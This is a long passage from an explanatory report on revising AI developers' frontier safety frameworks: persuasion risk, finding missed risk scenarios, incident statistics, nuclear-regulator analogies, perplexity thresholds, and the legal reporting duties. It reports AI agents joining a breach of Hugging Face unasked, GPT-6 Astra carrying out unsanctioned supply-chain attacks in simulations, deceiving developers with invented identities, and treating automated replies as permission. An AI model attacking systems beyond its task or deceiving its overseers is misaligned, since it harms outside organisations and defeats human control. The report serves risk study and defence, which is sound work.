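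The evidence on whether the harm is irremediable is mixed. thezvi argued that persuasion could be impossible to undo because the people who would have to stop it would already have been persuaded not to. The effect shrank by about 85 per cent within a year, which is some evidence against that, at least for one conversation with the models tested. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the experiments did not test whether repetition sustains the effect. Some decisions, such as a vote, are also hard to reverse even if the voter later changes their mind.

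OpenAI should therefore make persuasion a Research Category. The results do not meet its requirements for a Tracked Category, but they are a good reason to study the risk inside the framework. They also weaken OpenAI's argument for relying on monitoring after release. Monitoring can catch influence operations on OpenAI's own services, but it does not measure how much a conversation changes someone's mind.

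The Model Spec does not fill the gap. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 to make human agency one of five core values, and said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly under normal use might be highly persuasive if someone removed its safeguards.

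Google DeepMind already has an entry for manipulation, so it should update that entry. The experiments should raise its estimate of how close models are to the manipulation threshold, but they do not show that any model has reached it, because the threshold concerns high-stakes settings and severe harm. The experiments ended in May 2026, so they may understate what newer models can do.

Google DeepMind should also consider a lower threshold for manipulation. In April 2026 it introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that appear before a model reaches the company's main thresholds. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for risks from AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. The company says it may add others as its understanding develops. A sensible level for manipulation would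 be the point at which a model outperforms trained persuaders on a consequential decision and the effect lasts for months. Publishing such a measure would also partly answer frontierrisk's complaint, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### Should a risk have to be measurable?

thezvi objects to the criteria as a whole. He argues that a framework limited to specific, measurable dangers leaves out the ones people understand least, and that a developer cannot defend itself only against moves it can describe in detail. He was especially worried about autonomous replication, because a new benchmark had just suggested that models were close to it when OpenAI stopped tracking it.

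Thezvi also regretted that the 2025 version dropped an earlier safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had set up a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns", and the newer version no longer includes that language. He thinks OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once such risks become known, whereas the earlier approach was meant to take them seriously beforehand.

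This objection is partly wrong, because a risk that fails on measurability can still become a Research Category, as autonomous replication did, and OpenAI commits to working on a test for it. But Research Categories carry weaker duties, and OpenAI did not make persuasion one. A developer also partly controls whether a risk counts as measurable. If it does not pay for research on a risk, it will have no test, and it can then cite the missing test as a reason not to track the risk.

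Critics sometimes underrate the case for a short list. Every Tracked Category adds tests, reports and safeguards to each major release, and a threshold nobody can measure cannot trigger any of them. If the list is too long, staff may give the most likely catastrophe the same cursory check as everything else. thezvi accepts that priorities matter, and he did not object to moving nuclear risks down a tier. He also sees why a developer would leave out harms that people can deal with after they begin.

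Cost alone rarely justifies leaving a severe scenario off the list. If the harm would cost $200 billion, spending $5 million a year to keep the scenario on the list is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by more than one in 40,000. Few people can design a good test and interpret the results, so their time is scarcer than money. That is a reason to rank scenarios by how much an extra month of their time would reduce the risk, which would often favour studying a poorly understood danger over running more tests on a familiar one.

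A developer should use measurability to decide which tier a scenario goes in, but not whether to list it. A developer that cannot yet measure a risk can still assign someone to study it and limit what models may do in the meantime.

### A rule for the four decisions

Staff should first write down the steps that would lead to the worst credible version of the scenario. They can then make one of four decisions.

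| Decision | When to choose it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The path reaches the framework's bar for severity, AI adds something new, the harm would be immediate or hard to reverse, and a test exists | Support for each step from a test, an incident or an expert; results showing that the test separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones |
| Place under study | The path could reach the bar, but a step lacks support or nobody has a good test | A statement of what is missing, a person responsible, a review date, and a response tied to a specific result |
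| Decline | Even the worst credible version falls below the bar, people could readily reverse the harm, or older tools already make it just as easy | A written estimate of the worst version, the name of the team that will handle any smaller risk, and the result that would reopen the question |
| Remove | Something has closed the path, or new evidence shows that the scenario should never have met the standard | Repeated tests with full elicitation, or proof that a safeguard outside the model blocks the path even for much stronger models |

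Removing a scenario should require more evidence than the other decisions. Keeping an unneeded scenario wastes some testing, but a developer that removes a needed one also loses the tests that would have revealed the mistake. A period without the harm is weak evidence for removal, because a harm with a yearly probability of 1 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in any five-year period.

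A developer that removes a scenario because it has changed its criteria, as OpenAI did with persuasion, should say which criterion the scenario fails and what evidence would change the decision. It should also keep running the old tests until whoever takes over the risk has their own. A policy against political manipulation restricts what users may do but doesn't measure how persuasive a model is, so OpenAI would not have learned from it that its models could out-argue world champions.

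## Searching for other scenarios the list has missed

When staff find that a scenario was missing from the list, they should trust the rest of the list less. The same people wrote every entry using the same methods, so whatever made them overlook one danger may have made them overlook others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff see an 80 per cent chance that their list is nearly complete, with 99 per cent of incidents fitting some entry, and a 20 per cent chance that it is patchy, with only 80 per cent fitting. The first incident they log then fits no entry. That is 20 times as likely if the list is patchy, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of a patchy list from 20 to 83 per cent. The chance that the next incident also fits no entry rises from about 5 to 17 per cent, though adding the scenario they have just found should lower the second figure.

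The result depends heavily on whether earlier incidents fitted the list. If the previous 30 had all fitted, the probability that the list is patchy would be under 1 per cent. Staff should therefore also log incidents that fit the list, because they need that record to judge how serious one omission is.

### Following the assumption that failed

The easiest way to search is for staff to work out which belief made the missed scenario seem impossible or not worth listing, then look for other entries, tests and safeguards that depend on the same belief. The breach of Hugging Face contradicted at least three such beliefs.

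| Assumption that failed | What else may depend on it | What staff should check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents set up to work separately will do so | Tests in biology and AI research that score one agent at a time | Whether a group of agents crosses a threshold that a single agent does not |
| Agents in a sandbox cannot reach the internet | Every test that uses a version of the model that rarely refuses | What that version could do if it got out |
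| A test needs fewer safeguards than a product | Training runs and internal research tools | Whether monitors cover them, and who responds to an alert |

Searching for scenarios that share a fault with the one already found takes a few days if the register records the assumptions behind each entry, and much longer if staff have to reconstruct them. This search can't find scenarios that were missed for other reasons, so a developer also needs methods that don't start from the list.

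### Open-ended testing, logs and outsiders

In open-ended testing, testers look for anything dangerous a model can do or tends to do, instead of measuring a capability someone has already named. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI explained that this is needed because a developer can carefully evaluate everything that is natural to check and still miss something important.

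A developer could give a dozen people from different fields a week each with the model and its tools, and ask them to find the most worrying thing they can get it to do. They should not see the scenario list beforehand, because it would steer them towards familiar dangers. Staff would then compare each finding with the list and assess any that it doesn't cover as possible additions.

A search that finds no missing scenarios is only weak evidence that the list is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. Testers can try only a few of the combinations. Models are also getting better at recognising tests.

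Incident logs cover situations that no tester thought to create. They should include near misses, alerts from monitors and odd behaviour in transcripts, and one person should read the entries from every team. With a shared log, the people handling OpenAI's July outage might have known about the message board that another team had already seen.

Outside experts can help because they don't share the staff's assumptions. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public challenge the company ran in 2023, which offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of up to ten entrants who identified unusual but plausible areas of risk. The total of at most $250,000 in credits was a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. But the challenge was about preventing catastrophic misuse, so it was unlikely to attract entries about agents that attack another company without being asked.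 A developer that repeats the exercise should invite entries about any kind of danger.

### What developers have promised to look for

Few developers publicly commit to any of this. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). On the criterion for identifying unknown risks, nine scored 0 per cent and the other three scored at most 10 per cent, which means that the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, note that adversarial testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks".

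One researcher scored this part of each framework and two others reviewed the scores. The researchers counted only what the framework commits the company to. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because the researchers could not tell whether the practice had continued. They did not judge whether a promised process would work. Some scores are debatable. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, though G42 scored no more than 10 per cent on this criterion.

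In contrast to the zeros, Meta and Cohere each scored 50 per cent in the part of the study that covers the search for new risks after a model's release. Meta describes periodic workshops to develop new threat scenarios and says it may add entirely new areas of risk. But Stelling and colleagues object that Meta's process for adding them begins only once a model can carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, when it may be too late. They also found that no developer commits to using the results of adversarial testing to update its account of how harm could happen, so a tester can find a new danger without the list changing.

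The study shows that most developers had made no promise that outsiders could hold them to, though some may be searching privately. It does not cover Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 or other later frameworks. The categories OpenAI added in May 2026 and the extra capability levels Google DeepMind introduced in April widen the range of risks covered, but neither change commits the company to search for unknown risks. In a 2026 review of the wider literature, Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list even the ways people could misuse their systems.

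OpenAI had promised more in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in 2023, which described its list of tracked risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company committed to continually assessing whether to add a category and how to divide the new category into levels of risk. To find candidates, it would follow outside research and monitor misuse of its models.

OpenAI should restore that commitment in more detail. The passage on unknown risks set no schedule for the search and gave no way to tell whether it was working. Its two sources of leads would also have been poorly suited to catching the July breach, because no user was misusing the model. A stronger version would add the company's own tests and training runs as a source, name the person who reads the logs, and require open-ended testing of each major model before staff give it tools and network access.

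### Estimating how much a log has missed

Staff can use an incident log to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. They sort the incidents into types, count the types that appear exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of incidents. If a log of 40 incidents includes 6 types that appear only once, the chance is about 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent. This method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

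The reason is that 6 of the 40 incidents in the log are the only ones of their type. Each of those 6 would have been a new type of incident to someone who had seen only the other 39.

The algebra gives the same answer. If type *i* has probability *pᵢ* and the log holds *n* incidents, the expected number of types that appear exactly once is the sum of *n* × *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by *n* leaves the sum of *pᵢ* × (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that an incident belongs to a type absent from *n* − 1 others. Developers can therefore estimate this probability by dividing the number of types that appear once in the log by *n*, without knowing how many types exist or what the missing ones are.

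The estimate depends on how staff define a type, so they should settle the definitions before they count. If they decide that two of the six one-off incidents belong to the same type, four one-offs remain and the estimate falls to 10 per cent.

The estimate also requires the incidents to be independent and their probabilities to stay constant. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If staff logged each agent separately instead of logging one breach, a log of 40 incidents would grow to 739 entries and the estimate would fall below 1 per cent, even though the developer had learned nothing reassuring.

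New models break the assumption of stable probabilities, because an incident log from older models can't include behaviour that only a more capable model can produce. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) mainly argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it too. The 15 per cent estimate therefore applies only to continued use of the same models for the same purposes. When a developer releases a stronger model or gives an existing one new tools, staff should start a separate count and expect the true figure to be above 15 per cent until they have enough incidents to check.

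The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The next new type could be an agent that fills a disk with temporary files or one that shuts down a hospital, and either would count the same. To judge severity, staff need to ask how close each incident came to disaster.

### How the US nuclear regulator uses near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to look for precursors, which are events at nuclear plants that could have been early steps towards damage to the reactor core. The law requires plant operators to report certain events. NRC staff screen the reports, then run the serious ones through a computer model of that plant, which sets out the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to core damage.

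NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If something goes wrong, such as a plant losing outside power, staff calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given that event and any equipment that failed with it. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that period. An increase of at least one in a million makes the equipment problem a precursor. At one in a thousand, either kind of event counts as a significant precursor, and the NRC includes it in its reports to Congress.

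In 2024 the regulator received 165 reports, screened out 141 and analysed the other 24, nine of which were precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no operator had reported in this way. Over the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. An AI developer that only counted its incidents would miss such differences in risk between them.

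NRC staff also use the results to improve the plant models. A model is incomplete if it cannot represent an event that happened at a real plant, and staff have used events to add interactions between failures that share a cause, support systems the models had left out, and steps operators can take to recover.

Travers (1999) explains in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that the regulator set up the programme in response to a review of its approach to risk assessment. The reviewers had examined the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first attempt to calculate the probability of a severe accident at American plants. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling.

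The 1975 study had covered part of this sequence. It found that small losses of coolant, including through a relief valve that failed to close, were an important source of risk. But it studied two plants of other designs and did not properly account for operators who misunderstood the situation and made it worse. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977 after a valve stuck open, but the plant was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. A programme that ran such events through a plant model might have shown how dangerous the mistake would be at full power.

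AI developers could copy the procedure by asking, for each incident, which entry in the register it belongs to and how likely it was to lead to severe harm once it had begun. If no entry describes a scenario that the incident could have led to, the register has a gap, even if the incident itself was trivial.

Developers should also treat a missing safeguard as an event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off the monitors raises the weekly chance of severe harm from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Leaving them off for six weeks then adds a risk of about one in 1,850, even if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI ran its July evaluations with the monitors off, and under this rule staff would have had to record and justify that before the breach.

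AI developers' numbers would be much less reliable than the regulator's, because developers have a short record and a technology that changes every few months. The regulator's reviewers had decades of experience with similar equipment. They had assessed 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 and found 262 precursors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Hunter reports that the latest decade revealed no new ways for components to fail. AI developers can still rank their incidents by how close each came to severe harm, which takes less precision than calculating a probability.

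### Safeguards that do not depend on the list

Any of these searches can fail, so a developer also needs safeguards against dangers that nobody has identified. Monitoring every agent that uses tools, restricting network access and releasing a model to a few customers first would all limit many kinds of damage, even if nobody had described the harm beforehand. A framework can require these safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of general capability, whatever the scenario list contains.

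In November 2026, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide rule requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set out the idea in an essay on 22 November, and that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman followed with a post on 30 November. For the first threshold, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests focusing on whether people can monitor the model.

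The main measure would be perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Developers usually report its logarithm, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

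| Log-perplexity | Perplexity, assuming natural logarithms | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that surprising abilities have mainly come from better prediction, though nobody could tell beforehand which ability would appear at which score. He expects more such abilities in the next range of scores and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects the main ways of checking a model's intentions to become less reliable. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such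 as a successor to reading the model's written reasoning.

The biggest doubt is whether tracking perplexity would have given warning of past surprises. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the recent progress came from later stages of training. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. Between those releases, OpenAI released o3, which matched expert virologists at troubleshooting. A safeguard tied to perplexity alone could have missed that jump. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

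OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations". This helps only if the other evaluations are broad. A test of hacking or virology measures an ability someone has already thought of, so a set of such tests can be incomplete in the same way as the list. Broader measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, would capture gains from reasoning without anyone having to specify a harm, but they have the problems with cheating and long tasks that METR encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol.

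Comparing companies is also difficult because developers use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. According to Infocom, a Greek outlet citing TechCrunch, OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. These problems are serious for an industry-wide limit but matter less to a single developer that wants a trigger for its own models, because it can run every model on the same text.

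Nobody yet knows where to set the limit, and Pachocki proposed no figure or date. Text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor that no model can go below, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced thresholds would become too loose.

Without waiting for an industry agreement, a developer can choose two measures, perplexity and a broad test of long tasks, and set a margin for each. Whenever a new model beats the previous best by more than the margin on either measure, staff would repeat the open-ended tests, monitor all tool use and delay wider access until they had reviewed the results. The margins would be guesses at first, and staff should lower them if a model produces a surprising result without exceeding either one.

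## Writing the amendment and meeting the legal duties

Once staff know that a scenario was missing, or that a listed one is more likely than they thought, they must write an entry that testers, engineers and regulators can use. They should first save the old entry, because people soon forget what a list used to cover. They then write the new scenario, estimate its likelihood, assign its tests and safeguards, revise the other entries it affects, and publish the change with reasons.

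The example here is an agent that attacks systems outside its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models do this in simulations, and several developers have seen it happen outside simulations.

### Saving the old entry and recording the result

Staff should copy the old entry with its date, probability and reasoning, and lock the copy. Next to it, they should record the surprising result and the conditions that produced it.

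AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the result in this case. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. Before Astra's release, AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would attack out-of-bounds targets. Language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing touched a real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

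GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

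A record of only the percentage would leave out useful details. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI narrowed the instructions to named targets inside the local environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Vague permission may therefore explain some of the attacks, but not all.

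Staff should record conflicting results too. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation, but in OpenAI's own test of impossible tasks, Sol often exceeded its scope and Astra never did. Both results could be accurate because the tests differ, but Astra's zero in OpenAI's test is no longer a good reason to lower the estimate for Astra.

### Writing the scenario as a causal path

A scenario such as "The model behaves dangerously during testing" is too vague to test or prevent. Staff need to describe each step between an ordinary task and a severe harm, so they can look for evidence of each step and a way to stop it.

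Developers should first decide whether a person or the model starts the attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats malicious use of the model and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe cyber harm. This scenario follows the second route, in which the model attacks without being asked, so refusing criminals' requests does not protect against it.

| Step | Evidence so far | What could stop it |
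|---|---|---|
| A tester gives an agent a hard task with some safeguards off | OpenAI and AISI both ran such tests in 2026 | Other safeguards that stay on during tests |
| The agent can reach outside systems | AISI gave agents internet access; a configuration error exposed an Anthropic test | A network that blocks every connection except those on a short list |
| The agent decides that an outside attack would help, or takes vague wording as permission | Astra's response to the automated replies | Instructions on permitted internet use; automated replies that refuse permission |
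| The attack succeeds | The Hugging Face breach; an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Monitors that can halt a run; the target's own defences |
| The damage spreads to critical services | Reasoning only | A fast warning to the target and its customers |
| Severe harm follows before anyone can repair the systems | Reasoning only | Backup systems in hospitals and utilities |

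AISI's own tests in July provide some of the evidence for the early steps. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The attempts failed, and a human maintainer rejected the code an agent had submitted.

AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and had named several systems as out of scope. But it had not told them how they could and could not use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI. Clearer instructions take little effort to write, so the entry should include them as a safeguard, but not as the only one, given what Astra did after AISI narrowed its instructions.

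### From a test rate to a yearly likelihood

The 29.2 per cent figure is the share of simulated runs in which Astra completed an attack. Someone reading the register might mistake it for the probability that Astra causes harm, but AISI chose the situations because similar ones had gone wrong before, and a major safeguard was switched off. Simulated targets may also be easier to fool than real ones. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might act less cautiously because nothing is real, or more cautiously because it suspects a test.

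To estimate the yearly number of severe harms, staff have to multiply the test rate by four other factors:

expected severe harms per year = *N* × *a* × *q* × *f* × *h*

| Factor | Meaning | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | Runs per year that resemble the test | 2,000 | Invented; a developer can count its own |
| *a* | Share in which the agent completes an attack in simulation | 0.292 | AISI's measurement |
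| *q* | Share of those attacks that would also work on real targets | 0.25 | Invented, but informed by AISI's July runs |
| *f* | Share that gets past the developer's safeguards | 0.01 | Invented; a developer can test this |
| *h* | Chance that a successful attack leads to severe harm | 0.002 | Invented; the earlier rough figure of one breach in 500 |

The result is a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent. Multiplying only the first four factors gives 1.46 successful attacks a year, nearly all of them well short of severe harm. With Sol's rate of 6.3 per cent and everything else the same, the yearly risk would be 0.06 per cent.

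A little evidence supports setting *q* at 0.25. All ten runs in July failed. If real attempts succeeded 26 per cent of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time, so 0.25 looks cautious. But the July runs may not have been independent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month did succeed.

The developer has most control over *f*. If the safeguards were off for all 2,000 runs, the expected number of severe harms would rise a hundredfold, to 0.29 a year. The developer would learn more from testing whether its monitors and network controls stop an attack than from measuring Astra's rate more precisely.

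Safeguards also tend to fail for many runs at once. Suppose the 2,000 runs are spread across 20 evaluations of 100 runs each, and each evaluation has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that leaves all its runs exposed. The average is still 1.46 successful attacks a year, but only 18 per cent of years would have an exposed evaluation, and each exposed evaluation would produce about seven successful attacks on average. If the agents can also cooperate, those attacks may do more damage together than seven separate ones, so *h* should be higher. Staff should therefore check each evaluation's network before it starts, as well as monitor individual agents.

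The entry needs separate fields for likelihood, severity and confidence. Here the best estimate of likelihood is 0.3 per cent a year, the worst credible outcome is a simultaneous failure at many hospitals, and confidence is low because most of the factors are guesses. Staff should give the likelihood as a range and identify the factor that contributes most to its width. If *f* could be between one in 1,000 and one in ten, the yearly risk ranges from 0.03 to about 3 per cent.

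### The entry before and after

In the example below, both versions belong to an imaginary developer, and the probabilities are invented.

| Field | Version 1, May 2026 | Version 2, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An agent under test gets out of its sandbox and damages the developer's own systems | An agent working on any task attacks another organisation without being asked, and the damage spreads to critical services |
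| Yearly likelihood of severe harm | 0.01 per cent | 0.3 per cent (range 0.03 to 3) |
| Worst credible severity | Loss of the developer's oversight | Many hospitals' systems fail at once |
| Confidence | Medium | Low; the failure rate of safeguards is the largest uncertainty |
| Evidence | Staff judgement; no incidents | The Hugging Face breach; AISI's July runs and September simulation |
| Tests | One agent tries to leave a sandbox | Single agents and groups, with broad and narrow instructions, and with classifiers on and off |
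| Threshold | The model escapes in more than half of runs | The model completes any out-of-scope attack in simulation and can write working exploits |
| Safeguards | Sandbox; monitoring of public products | Blocked network by default; monitoring of every run with tools; replies that refuse permission; a person on call who can stop the run |
| Owner | "Security team" | A named manager with access to every team's incident logs |
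| Next review | May 2027 | January 2027, or after any attack on an outside system |

The old confidence rating was a mistake, and staff should keep a record of it. The rating was "medium" even though no incidents or outside tests supported the figure, which suggests that other entries may have the same problem.

A model meets the new threshold only if it has both the tendency to attack and the ability to do damage. A model that often exceeds its scope but cannot write an exploit needs correction, though not the most expensive controls. Testing with classifiers on and off shows how much protection they provide. Testing agents in groups would cover the cooperation that single-agent tests missed, though the first results will deserve little confidence.

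The owner needs to be a named person rather than a team, because each member of a team can assume that another is dealing with the problem. The owner also needs access to every team's logs, as OpenAI's July outage showed.

### Revising related entries and reassessing models in use

Version 1 depended on the assumption that a test network connects only to what its designers intended. Staff should search the register for other entries that depend on it and mark them for review the same day. For example, an entry on biological design tools may depend on the assumption that a version of the model without safeguards never leaves the test environment. For each marked entry, staff should either find separate evidence that the network is sealed or recalculate the likelihood without assuming that it is.

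AISI has since found another network that did not work as intended. It built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to simulate the network of a well-defended business. Agents started with no passwords and had to gain control of the research department's computers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. But a faulty router setting let an agent pretend to be inside the network and skip machines it was supposed to break into first.

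The result is still relevant to *q*, the share of attacks that would work on real targets. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The defences had no human security staff, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the company had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A developer could reasonably raise *q* from 0.25 to 0.5 for targets without such a team, which would double their estimated risk.

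GPT-6 Astra had been available to customers for about three months when AISI published this result, so an amendment that applied only to future models would leave it out. Staff should run the new tests on every model still in use, including internal ones, starting with those that are most capable and have the widest access. On AISI's evidence, Astra comes first, because it completed the most out-of-scope attacks and defeated the hardened network. Sol comes next, and GPT-5.5, which completed no attacks, can wait. If a released model crosses the new threshold, the developer has to add the safeguards to the existing product or restrict access until it can.

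### What the law requires, and by when

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the most detailed duties, with ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

Under the code, developers first identify the severe, large-scale risks from a model, taking into account serious incidents and near misses. They then write scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which goes further than most developers' own frameworks.

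A surprising result can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework early. Possible grounds include a near miss involving the signatory's own model or a similar one, and a material change in what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI's breach could therefore give another company reason to reassess, if the two companies' models are similar and the breach suggests that the risk is unacceptable.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, binds large developers and puts more emphasis on informing the public. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change.

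| Duty | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it is inadequate | At least once a year |
| Explain a change | A change log with what changed, why, the version number and the date | A written justification for any material change |
| Share the new version | Unredacted, with the EU's AI Office, within five business days of approval | With the public, within 30 days |
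| Report a serious incident | Within 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

If a board approved the amended entry on Thursday 1 October 2026, the developer would have to give it to the AI Office by 8 October and make it available to the Californian public by 31 October. Staff should therefore write the reasons for the amendment before they ask for approval.

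The deadlines for reporting incidents are tighter and start when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, the first report was due by 25 July. The code then requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, which is much of what staff need for the causal path.

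New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach to published frameworks but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. A developer subject to all three regimes should plan around the shortest deadline for each kind of incident.

These duties leave a developer plenty of freedom over what its list contains. A company could meet every deadline with a vague scenario, a "moderate" rating and a one-line reason. The code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to allow a safety margin that takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer that has recorded its old forecasts can calculate how often it was wrong and by how much.

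### Why OpenAI has two bars for harm

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its harm threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. This is because OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations, and the threshold closely follows the one in SB 53, which also counts serious injuries to more than 50 people. The *Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks and may go beyond what the law requires.

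The new scenario therefore needs a separate likelihood for each document. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one successful attack in 50 causes at least $1 billion in losses and one in 500 meets the higher threshold. At 1.46 successful attacks a year, the yearly risk is about 3 per cent at the $1 billion threshold and 0.3 per cent at the higher one. A developer that reported only the lower figure would understate the risk under California's definition by a factor of ten.

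The scenario may also belong under different headings in the two frameworks. It fits best under cybersecurity in the *Preparedness Framework*, but better under loss of control in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, where that heading includes a model evading its developer's controls. Each entry should refer to the other so that staff do not update only one.

OpenAI has named the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. It promises to publish material updates to that document within 30 days, with justifications. Before publishing them, it will present them to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company. The legal duty therefore appears to apply to this document and not to the *Preparedness Framework*, where OpenAI sets out its Critical threshold and its criteria for tracking a risk. OpenAI should justify changes to both documents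 in writing.

OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to both the breach and Astra nearing the Critical threshold. The breach is a reason to add or widen a scenario, while Astra's ability is a reason to raise the probability of an existing one. The change log should give a reason for each change, because a single explanation for the whole rewrite would hide which event led to which change.

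### Amending the policy or the report on a model

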